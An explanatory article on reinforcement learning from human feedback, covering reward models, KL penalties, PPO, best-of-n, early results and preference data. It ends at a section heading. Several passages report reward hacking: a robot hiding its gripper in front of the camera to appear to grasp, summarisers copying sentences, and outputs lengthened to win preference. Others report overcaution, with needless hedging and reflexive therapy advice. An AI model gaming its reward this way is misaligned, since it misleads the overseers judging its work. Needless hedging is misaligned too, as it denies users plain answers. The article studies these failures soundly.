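# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: how it has been refined and where its gains stop

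## What is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and how does it work?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. People look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their picks, and further training shifts the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind brought the idea to deep learning in 2017, using simulated robots and Atari games. OpenAI applied it to a general-purpose language model with InstructGPT in early 2022. When OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year, it said it had used the same methods.

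RLHF is now one stage of a longer process. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, updated through 2026) describes recipes with many rounds of training, some of which use automatic checks of mathematics or code instead of human judgement. These recipes still build on the three steps of the InstructGPT pipeline: train a model to imitate good answers, learn a score from human comparisons, then train the model to score higher.

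### From a base model to an assistant

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Given the beginning of a document, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and repeatedly sampling from those probabilities produces a continuation. An answer is only one of many plausible continuations. Lambert gives Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The output starts with George W. Bush, then mentions the governor of Florida and John McCain, and eventually turns to gambling regulations and facts about the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built on the same base model, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

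Both models produced the right name, so the base model contained the fact but did not tend to answer questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the InstructGPT paper, attributes this to the training objective, because predicting the next token on a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. A larger model gets better at prediction but not necessarily at following instructions.

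Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the first step. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to prompts, and trained its base model, GPT-3, on about 13,000 prompts paired with these answers. The model still learns to predict the next token, as in its original training, but usually only its predictions of the answer's tokens are scored. This is enough to make the model respond to a question with an answer.

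Supervised fine-tuning has two weaknesses. Somebody has to write every example, and the training pulls the model towards one particular text, token by token, with no way to mark another answer as bad or show which of two decent answers is better. RLHF supplies both kinds of information and applies them to the whole answer.

### Collecting comparisons

In the second step, people judge answers instead of writing them. Ouyang and colleagues showed each labeller a prompt with four to nine answers from their models and asked for a ranking. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36. The data set covered 33,000 prompts.

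In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) sought a method for tasks in which a person can recognise the right behaviour but cannot demonstrate it, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a body very unlike a human's.

The reason for asking people to compare answers rather than score them is that comparisons don't require a shared scale, though a score from 1 to 10 seems to carry more information. One judge's 7 is another's 5, and a judge who has just read ten terrible answers may give the eleventh a generous 7. Christiano and colleagues found comparisons easier for people to give in some domains and just as useful for learning what they wanted. Lambert reports that language model developers commonly train on relative judgements and treat any ratings they collect as extra information.

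Comparisons are still noisy. The labellers who produced the InstructGPT training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time, when random choices would have agreed 50% of the time.

### The reward model

A reward model turns these choices into a number for each answer. It normally starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model. The developer replaces the final layer, which outputs probabilities for the next token, with one that outputs a single score, the reward.

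The link between rewards and choices comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each item a positive strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's share of their combined strength. If the strength is written as the exponential of a reward r, this becomes

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

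The function σ is the logistic function. If two answers have equal rewards, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-scored answer's chance rises to 73% when the difference is 1, 88% when it is 2 and 95% when it is 3. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often the stronger one wins. Because only the gap matters, adding 100 to every reward changes no prediction, and a reward of 4.2 means nothing by itself. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to set the zero point themselves, by shifting the scores until the contractors' own answers averaged 0.

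The 73% for a reward difference of 1 is the probability that one judge picks the favourite, whereas the 73% agreement between labellers is the probability that two judges make the same choice. If each judge picks the favourite with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1−p)². If every pair were equally hard, 73% agreement would imply that each judge picks the favourite about 84% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of roughly 1.65. Real pairs vary a great deal in difficulty.

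To train the reward model, one asks how probable it made the choices that people actually made. For a prompt x with preferred answer y_w and rejected answer y_l, the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

A reward model that scores the two answers equally has a loss of 0.69. The loss falls to 0.31 if the model scores the preferred answer 1 point higher, and rises to 1.31 if it scores the rejected answer 1 point higher. The strength of the correction equals the probability the model gave to the rejected answer being better, which is 27% when the preferred answer is ahead and 73% when the rejected answer is ahead. Training therefore corrects the model most strongly on the comparisons it gets most confidently wrong, including some that were labelled by mistake.

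The Bradley-Terry model is a convenient simplification that reduces everything people care about to one number, so it cannot represent two groups of judges who want opposite things, or a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. It also implies that judges' error rate falls toward zero as the gap between two scores widens. Christiano and colleagues instead assumed a 10% chance that a person responds at random, which caps any predicted preference at 95%.

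Ouyang and colleagues tested how well reward models predict labellers' choices by splitting their labellers into five groups and training models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72% of the choices made by labellers in the training groups and 70% of those made by the remaining group. That is close to the rate at which the labellers agreed with each other.

### What the training maximises

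The third step treats the language model as a policy, a probability distribution over answers to a given prompt, and adjusts it to earn more reward. The policy as it stood before this step, usually the SFT model, is the reference policy. For each prompt x, training aims to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where π is the policy, π_ref the reference policy and λ the KL weight (many papers write β). The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The second is a charge for moving away from the reference policy. It uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

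$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right].$$

To estimate the KL divergence between the new policy and the reference policy, researchers sample many answers from the new policy, calculate how many times more likely each answer has become, and average the natural logarithms of these ratios. The result is measured in nats. An unchanged policy has a KL divergence of 0. A policy that always gives one particular answer, to which the reference policy gave a one in a thousand chance, has a KL divergence of ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats.

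The penalty for moving away from the reference policy is needed because the reward is only a stand-in for what people want. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Christiano and colleagues raised this concern about reward functions written by hand. A robot trained on a simple formula for scrambling eggs, for example, may maximise the formula without producing anything a person would call scrambled eggs. A learned reward model has a similar problem because it is trained only on comparisons between the kind of answers that earlier models wrote, and its scores become less reliable as the policy's answers move away from those. With enough optimisation, the reward keeps rising while the answers get worse, which is called overoptimisation. The penalty also helps the model keep the abilities it already had.

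The objective has an exact solution, which Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give as the common starting point of many methods:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\lambda}.$$

Take the reference probability of each answer, multiply it by exp(reward/λ), and divide by the total Z so that the probabilities add up to 1. To see why nothing can beat this, substitute it into the objective. The terms rearrange into

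$$\lambda \ln Z(x) \;-\; \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first part does not depend on the policy. The second is a KL divergence, which is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. So the best policy is π*.

Suppose a prompt has two answers, equally likely under the reference policy, with rewards 1 and 0. At λ = 1, the better answer gets weight 0.5 × e ≈ 1.36 and the worse one gets 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Normalising these weights gives probabilities of 73% and 27%. Halving λ raises the better answer's probability to 88%.

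| KL weight λ | Probability of the better answer | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 0.03 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 98% | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.69 |

A small λ means strong optimisation. At λ = 1, the best policy reaches an objective of 0.73 − 0.11 = 0.62. Always giving the better answer yields 1 − 0.69 = 0.31, which is less than the 0.5 from leaving the model unchanged.

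The 73% at λ = 1 matches the earlier Bradley-Terry figure because, when two answers start out equally likely, a policy trained with λ = 1 gives A over B exactly as often as the reward model predicts a judge would choose it. When λ is below 1, training exaggerates the judges' preferences, and a 73% majority among them can become near-certainty in the model's output.

The starting probabilities matter as much as the rewards. If the reference policy gave the better answer 1% of the time, λ = 1 would raise that to 2.7%, λ = 0.5 to 6.9%, and λ = 0.1 to about 99.5%. An answer with a reference probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward.

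Nobody can apply the formula directly to a language model, because Z is a sum over every possible answer, and there are too many to add up. The early systems approached the solution by trial and error. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a later method, rearranges the formula to train on comparisons without a separate reward model.

### Proximal policy optimisation

InstructGPT used a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed it for robots and video games, but it also works for language models if each answer is treated as a short game with the score at the end.

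1. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts. This needs no human labels; InstructGPT drew on 31,000 prompts from OpenAI's customers.
2. The reward model scores each finished answer. The reference policy, which stays frozen, supplies its own probability for every token, and the program subtracts the KL penalty token by token.
3. A further model, the value function, estimates at each token how much reward is still to come. The gap between what followed and this estimate is the advantage: positive if things turned out better than expected, negative if worse.
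4. An update to the policy's parameters makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. The value function gets an update of its own, towards better estimates.
5. After a few passes over the same batch, the program discards it, and the updated policy writes new answers.

Reusing a batch saves computation, but simpler algorithms can go wrong when they do it because the policy has changed since it produced the answers. PPO addresses this by clipping, which uses the ratio between a token's probability now and its probability when the batch was sampled, and removes any incentive to push that ratio beyond a set range, typically 0.8 to 1.2. For example, if a token had a 10% probability when sampled and has a positive advantage, raising its probability above 12% does not improve the objective further. Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on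 seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it, with the latter lowered by one task on which training left the policy far worse than random.

Clipping limits how far the policy moves in one round, but small moves over many rounds can still add up to a large change. The KL penalty limits the total distance from the reference policy. Lambert notes that many developers turn this penalty off in the newer training on reasoning problems with automatically checked answers.

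In *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of the same textbook, Lambert counts four models in a PPO run: the policy, the reward model, the frozen reference policy and the value function. All four are usually large language models, and the computing resources they require are a good part of why researchers looked for simpler algorithms.

The pipeline can also be repeated by collecting new comparisons on the current policy's answers, training a new reward model on them and then training the policy again. Ouyang and colleagues describe this loop, though most of their comparisons came from the SFT models. Christiano and colleagues ran the loop continuously and found that fresh comparisons kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

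### Best-of-n

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which involves no reinforcement learning. The reference policy generates n answers, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. This leaves the policy's parameters unchanged and requires no tuning beyond the choice of n, but every reply requires generating n answers.

Best-of-n still defines a policy, because the answers that survive selection follow a different distribution from the ones that went in. Researchers therefore place it on the same scale as a trained model by its KL divergence, for which the usual formula is

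$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

If all possible answers are ranked from lowest to highest reward, and u is an answer's position in that ranking on a scale from 0 to 1, then u is uniformly distributed for a single sample. For the best of n samples, u has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from single sampling is therefore the average of ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under this density, which equals ln n plus (n−1) times the average of ln u. That average is −1/n, so the KL divergence is ln n − (n−1)/n.

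The formula gives a distance of 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16, and only 5.9 for n = 1,000. The distance grows with the logarithm of n, so each further nat takes nearly three times as many samples. The gain in quality flattens as well. Beirami and colleagues prove that the reward model ranks the best of n answers above a fresh answer from the reference policy at most n/(n+1) of the time, or 80% for n = 4 and 94% for n = 16.

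They also show that the KL formula, which earlier papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound, because its derivation assumes that the n samples are all different. With the two equally likely answers from the example above, best-of-4 returns the better one 94% of the time, failing only when all four samples are bad. Its true KL divergence is 0.46 nats, not 0.64. As n grows, the true value levels off at ln 2, or 0.69, while the formula's value grows without limit. The error is at most 2n(n−1) times the probability of the most likely single answer. It is negligible for a long reply, where any exact wording is extremely improbable, but can be most of the formula's value for a question with a one-word answer.

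## What did the first systems trained this way gain?

### Robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues used tasks that already had a score, eight involving simulated robots and seven Atari games. They hid the score from the learner, trained it on human comparisons instead, and then used the score to grade the result. They also removed subtler hints, such as an episode ending when the robot fell over. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, watched pairs of clips lasting a second or two, and usually picked the better clip within 3 to 5 seconds.

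On the robot tasks, systems trained on 700 comparisons nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true score. For a four-legged robot called Ant, training on the contractors' choices worked better than training on those of a simulated judge that always chose the clip with the higher true score. The researchers had asked the contractors to favour clips in which the robot stood upright, which proved useful.

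The Atari results, from 5,500 comparisons per game, were more mixed. In the racing game Enduro, a learner that explores at random seldom overtakes another car, so the game's score gives it little to learn from. People rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the policy trained on their choices beat the one trained on the score. In Q*bert, the policy trained on human choices never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. In Breakout and Space Invaders, even training with an error-free simulated judge produced weaker play than training on the game's score. Each result with human judges comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

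Each task took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time, and people reviewed less than 1% of what the policy did in training. For Atari, the researchers estimated that labour cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and computing about $25.

The first systems also learned behaviours for which no score existed. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which one person made in less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post announcing the work, reports that the researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the trick by hand and got a less elegant flip.

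Two failures from this work had different causes. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the policy for Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless identical rallies. The reward model had learned only part of the goal, and fresh comparisons could correct it. In the other failure, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The reward model correctly predicted what the judges would approve of, but the judges were mistaken, so more comparisons from the same camera would have reinforced the trick. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth.

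### Summaries that copied

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. Labellers working through Scale AI chose the best of four continuations of a text.

Changing the model's style was easy. After training on 5,000 human choices, labellers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time when the goal was cheerful text and 86% when it was vivid description. For cheerful text, they also preferred the model's continuations 77% of the time to those of a model trained with an automatic sentiment classifier. Using 20,000 choices instead of 5,000 brought no clear improvement.

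Summarisation went less well. After training on 60,000 human choices, the model wrote summaries that labellers preferred to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. This worried the researchers, who found that the model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news, skipping greetings and other preamble. A simple program that returned the first three sentences beat the trained model 55% to 45% on Reddit and 60% to 40% on news.

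Labellers may have preferred copied sentences because these are usually true, and the instructions told them to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each source, the copying model was accurate on 26 Reddit posts and 29 news articles. A model fine-tuned on human-written summaries was accurate on only 8 and 19, because it paraphrased badly and mixed up names. But accuracy alone doesn't explain why labellers liked copied text so much better than summaries by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers were checking mainly for copying, which is quick. The researchers agreed with one another on the best answer about 60% of the time, but with the labellers only about 40% of the time; random choices would have agreed 25% of the time. The researchers called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people whose choices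 had trained it.

An accident during the project shows how thoroughly a model can learn its labellers' instructions. Labellers had instructions to give sexually explicit continuations very low ratings. A coding error flipped the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty, so training pushed the model towards the worst-rated text while keeping it fluent. The researchers were asleep during the run, and when they woke, the model was producing only sexually explicit text.

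### Better judges, better summaries

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, returned to summarisation with larger models and much more attention to the judges. According to OpenAI's account of the project, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the team hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour rather than by the summary, which removed one reason to rush. The researchers trained the contractors, answered their questions in a chat room and monitored their agreement throughout. When choosing between two summaries, contractors agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

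"Learning to summarize from human feedback" (2020) collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on these comparisons to those written by the posts' authors 61% of the time. For a model about ten times larger, trained only to imitate the authors' summaries, the figure was 43%.

Some of the gain came from length, because labellers tended to prefer longer summaries and the models' summaries grew to the maximum allowed. Correcting for length reduced the win rate of the larger feedback model, which had 6.7 billion parameters, from about 70% to 65%. Length also explained about a third of its lead over a supervised model of the same size. The rest of the gain carried over to other material. Without any training on news summaries, the larger model did almost as well on news articles as a model fine-tuned for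 them, and its summaries were about half as long.

Beating the reference summaries was easier than it sounds. These more carefully supervised labellers still preferred a news article's first three sentences to its reference summary, and the researchers generally agreed when they checked. So careless labelling probably doesn't explain all of the strange 2019 results, because some of the human-written references were poor.

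The comparison with supervised learning has a similar weakness. The supervised models imitated what Reddit users had written, while the feedback models learned from thousands of hours of judgements by paid, monitored labellers. Stiennon and colleagues could not afford an equivalent amount of good demonstrations, so their experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from using comparisons and how much from better data. They also found that training harder against the reward model eventually made the summaries worse.

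### InstructGPT

InstructGPT extended the method from one task to whatever OpenAI's customers asked for. Customers wrote about four-fifths of the prompts whose answers labellers ranked. Most of these prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% asked for classification or question answering, the usual tasks in academic benchmarks.

The best-known result is that labellers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. This partly reflects how badly a base model follows instructions. Comparisons at equal size are more informative. The 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT beat plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and beat GPT-3 with a prompt containing examples of good behaviour 71% of the time. It won about 73% of the time against a model of the same size that had only had supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations,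 which is the best measure of what training on human comparisons with reinforcement learning added.

It was also cheap. Training the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computation that OpenAI had spent on GPT-3.

Ouyang and colleagues report two main gains in truthfulness. In tasks such as summarising a supplied text, where the answer should use only information from the source, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, though the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than GPT-3 at the same size.

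Whether InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 depended on the prompt. When told to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but without that instruction the advantage disappeared. When told to be biased and offensive, the largest InstructGPT was more toxic, averaging 0.40 on an automatic toxicity scale against 0.29 for GPT-3. InstructGPT showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias.

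This looks more like a gain in obedience than in good behaviour, which matches the labelling instructions. During training, labellers were told to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. The final evaluation reversed that order. In one published example, the prompt was a question about how to steal from a grocery store. GPT-3 continued with more questions of the same kind, while InstructGPT gave advice on how to do it.

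InstructGPT also hedged unnecessarily, a habit that may have come from the labellers too. When asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. The researchers had told labellers to reward humility about uncertain facts, and they suspected that the reward model had learned to favour hedging in general.

### The alignment tax

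The same training made the model worse at some things. Researchers call a loss of ability caused by alignment training an alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues worried that a high tax would push people towards models that were more capable and less aligned. Their scores for the 175-billion-parameter models, with a few worked examples in each prompt, were:

| Test | GPT-3 | After supervised fine-tuning | After RLHF | After RLHF with pretraining text mixed in |
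|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reasoning over a passage) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The last column shows the remedy. During reinforcement learning, the researchers also trained the model to predict ordinary text from GPT-3's original training data. This adds one term to the objective:

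$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{pretraining data}}\,[\ln \pi(x)],$$

where γ sets how much the old task counts. The mixture used eight pretraining examples for every answer the policy wrote and roughly doubled the training time. It hardly changed labellers' preferences, and the final InstructGPT models all used it.

On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, even a KL penalty 100 times the usual one failed to restore the scores on SQuAD and DROP, and it greatly reduced the reward. The penalty is meant to keep the policy near its starting point, but it probably failed because it applies only to answers to the training prompts. It does little to protect abilities that those prompts rarely use, whereas a broad sample of text exercises many of them.

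Mixing in text did not reverse the decline on every benchmark either. On DROP without worked examples, GPT-3 scored 27.5. Supervised fine-tuning had already lowered the score to 15.8 before RLHF lowered it to 13.1, and the RLHF model with mixed-in text scored only 15.2.

Later measurements of the tax vary a good deal. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) reported that Sparrow, DeepMind's dialogue assistant, had a negligible loss on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and none on TruthfulQA, compared with the same base model given only a dialogue prompt. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) found a substantial tax on reading, common-sense and translation tests, and the tax grew as the reward rose. Averaging the model's parameters from before and after RLHF gave the best trade-off between reward and tax among the remedies it compared.

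The alignment tax persists in newer base models. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) tested an add-on that is trained on a reward and has an adjustable strength. Raising the strength from 0 to 2 improved TruthfulQA scores by about 7 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 5 for Qwen2.5 7B. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama's score fell by about 2 points and Qwen's by nearly 17. The paper describes the overall loss of reasoning ability as slight, which is hard to reconcile with the Qwen result.

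### Who judged the answers

Most of InstructGPT's gains were measured as win rates, judged by labellers who had also produced the training data. OpenAI chose them partly because they agreed with its researchers, who wrote the instructions and settled doubtful cases. The labellers were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. The customers who wrote the prompts did not judge the answers, and the labellers had to guess from the prompt alone what a customer wanted.

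Ouyang and colleagues tested whether InstructGPT had merely learned the quirks of its 40 labellers by hiring a second group who had contributed no training data. The second group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first, which is good evidence that it had not. But both groups came from the same vendors and did the same kind of task, so the comparison would not reveal mistakes they shared. If both groups find a confident wrong answer convincing, the second will also count it as an improvement.

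## What has better preference data added?

As reinforcement learning improved InstructGPT, its reward model had to score answers that were better than most of the ones it had been trained on. Anthropic and Meta responded to this problem by collecting new comparisons as their models improved. Other developers tried to improve the labels by choosing and instructing labellers more carefully, discarding doubtful comparisons, or having language models judge the answers.

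### Fresh comparisons

A reward model's accuracy, the share of people's choices it predicts correctly, tends to fall as the policy improves. Part of the fall is unavoidable, because people find it harder to choose between answers that are closer in quality. If two answers from an early model typically differ by 1 point of reward, even a perfect reward model predicts only 73% of choices. If training makes both answers good and shrinks the difference to 0.5, that falls to 62%.

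The rest of the fall occurs because the clues a reward model relies on stop working. The model learns whatever separated good answers from bad ones in its training data, and a better policy makes different mistakes. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) compares a new set of labelled answers from NVIDIA with its predecessor, *HelpSteer* (2023). In the older data, labellers' ratings of coherence and helpfulness had a correlation of 0.63. Stronger models wrote most of the newer answers, nearly all of which were coherent, and the correlation fell to 0.50. The correlation between correctness and helpfulness rose from 0.85 to 0.94. The prompts had changed too, but for a reward model that had learned to look for coherence, it would have been a weaker guide to helpfulness in the newer answers.

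Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe Anthropic's attempt to keep up. Crowdworkers chatted with models of 52 billion parameters and chose between two replies at each turn. The answers came from progressively better systems:

| Source of the answers | Comparisons for helpfulness | Accuracy of the final reward model |
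|---|---|---|
| Initial model, before any RLHF | 44,000 | 74% |
| Best-of-n from that model, usually with n = 16 | 52,000 | 70% |
| RLHF policies, replaced roughly weekly for five weeks | 22,000 | 67% |

Good answers are harder to tell apart. Unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain much of the decline, since the final reward model had trained on all three kinds of answer.

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the assistant trained with the weekly data to one trained without it, but the weekly version also had about 20% more comparisons and better training settings. Bai and colleagues therefore trained two policies with identical settings and about 44,000 comparisons each, one using only answers from the initial model and the other using equal shares from all three sources. Crowdworkers again preferred the policy with the mixed data. This is good evidence that newer comparisons help even when the total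 number stays the same, but it doesn't separate the effect of weekly retraining from that of using best-of-16 answers.

Meta did the same on a larger scale. *Llama 2* (2023) reports more than 1.4 million comparisons, collected in weekly batches, compared with about 166,000 in the Anthropic data that Meta also used. Labellers wrote a prompt and chose between answers from two versions of the model. Meta trained five RLHF versions in turn and gathered comparisons on the latest model before each new round, because the reward model's accuracy could otherwise "quickly degrade". That accuracy was still rising with more data when collection ended. The amount of data, the reward models and eventually the training algorithm also changed between rounds, so the improvement from the first version to the fifth can't be attributed only to using comparisons from the latest model.

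New data could not simply replace the old. Meta trained the third version of Llama 2-Chat only on the best answers sampled from the second, and it was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines. Adding back the best answers from earlier rounds fixed this.

Fresh data is also awkward to buy. Lambert says a small contract with a labelling company costs around $500,000 and delivers weekly batches over about six weeks. Buyers have to book labellers for mathematics or programming weeks ahead. They hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. If a team isn't ready to train on a batch when it arrives, the model changes before the batch is used and the comparisons become outdated.

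### More careful labelling

About 20 crowdworkers had produced roughly 80% of Anthropic's early data. Unusually, the researchers decided whom to keep by how well they wrote and how varied their conversations were, without checking whether their choices between replies were sound. Crowdworkers and researchers agreed only about 63% of the time, compared with 77% in the summarisation work of Stiennon and colleagues, and the crowdworkers often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work. Even so, crowdworkers preferred the final assistant's replies to those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time. A reward model can learn a lot from noisy labels because random errors partly cancel out over many comparisons.

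Errors in the instructions given to crowdworkers do not average out. To collect data on harmlessness, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic asked crowdworkers to provoke the model and pick the more harmful of two replies, so the conversations drifted towards bad behaviour and contained few examples of a thoughtful refusal. Some early policies learned to recommend therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues advised other developers to have people choose the better reply instead.

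NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 is a small, carefully checked dataset of about 10,000 pairs of answers. At least three people rated each answer from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and four other qualities. If they disagreed strongly, two more people rated it, and only the three closest ratings counted. Reviewers checked the work and removed unreliable labellers. NVIDIA and its vendor threw out about half of all the ratings.

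Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.79 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of that increase is automatic, since deleting disagreements always raises agreement. A better test is what a reward model learns from the data. Wang, Dong and colleagues trained the same base model, Llama 3 70B, on four datasets and scored the results on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer:

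| Training data | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 66.1 | 93.3 | 59.7 | 56.8 | 54.9 |
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | 73.9 | 94.4 | 54.6 | 81.2 | 65.6 |
| Open Assistant, labelled by volunteers | 79.1 | 91.3 | 59.2 | 76.0 | 89.9 |
| HelpSteer2 | 88.8 | 91.3 | 80.3 | 92.8 | 90.7 |

HelpSteer2 brought no improvement on ordinary chat, where all the datasets were good enough. Its largest advantage was on hard chat, where both answers look reasonable. Some of its advantage came from the stronger models used to write its answers. On an optional set of older preference tests, the reward model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 66.5, slightly below the 68.8 scored by the model trained on Anthropic's data.

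A labeller can also record how much better the preferred answer is. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had people compare the same answers and mark the winner as slightly better, better or much better, which gave each pair a strength m of 1, 2 or 3. The comparisons showed differences that ratings missed, as labellers consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

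There are two simple ways to put the strength into the reward model's loss. With Δ as the preferred answer's score minus the other's,

$$\text{margin loss} = -\ln\sigma(\Delta - m), \qquad \text{scaled loss} = -m\,\ln\sigma(\Delta).$$

The margin loss, which Meta used for Llama 2 with its own values of m, pushes the scores of a "much better" pair further apart. The scaled loss treats such a pair as if it appeared three times in the data. If the reward model scores both answers equally, the correction for m = 3 is 3 times as strong as for m = 1 under the scaled loss, but only 1.3 times as strong under the margin loss. Once the scores of a "much better" pair are 3 points apart, the scaled loss makes almost no further correction, while the margin loss still corrects at about half its maximum strength.

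Reward models trained from scratch scored 91.5 on RewardBench without preference-strength labels, 91.5 with the margin loss and 92.7 with the scaled loss. Models first trained on the helpfulness ratings scored 92.7, 93.0 and 93.7 respectively. Asking labellers how strongly they preferred a response therefore added about 1 point when the labels were used in the scaled loss.

Discarding weak comparisons can help more, at least with noisy data. Anthropic dropped pairs if the labeller had expressed only the weakest preference. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, filtered the remaining data again. They trained a reward model on it, ranked the pairs by the difference between the two scores, and trained a new reward model only on the pairs with the largest differences. They then ran RLHF and asked GPT-4 whether it preferred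 the policy's answer to the one that the human labeller had chosen. The table shows how often it did, with the share of data used in brackets:

| Model | All data | Random subset | Largest differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 65% | 62% (70%) | 70% (40%) |
| Llama 2 7B | 80% | 80% (40%) | 90% (60%) |
| Mistral 7B | 64% | 69% (60%) | 75% (50%) |

Lin and colleagues reported the best result from several subset sizes, which makes the subsets look better, but they did this for both the random and the filtered subsets. Many of the discarded labels were probably wrong. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on fewer than half of the pairs in the lowest fifth and on 83% in the highest fifth.

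Results generally got worse when the filter kept less than about half of the data, perhaps because only easy comparisons were left. Filtering also works against fresh collection, which aims to obtain comparisons between two good answers, because those comparisons tend to have small differences.

### Specialists, and millions of public comparisons

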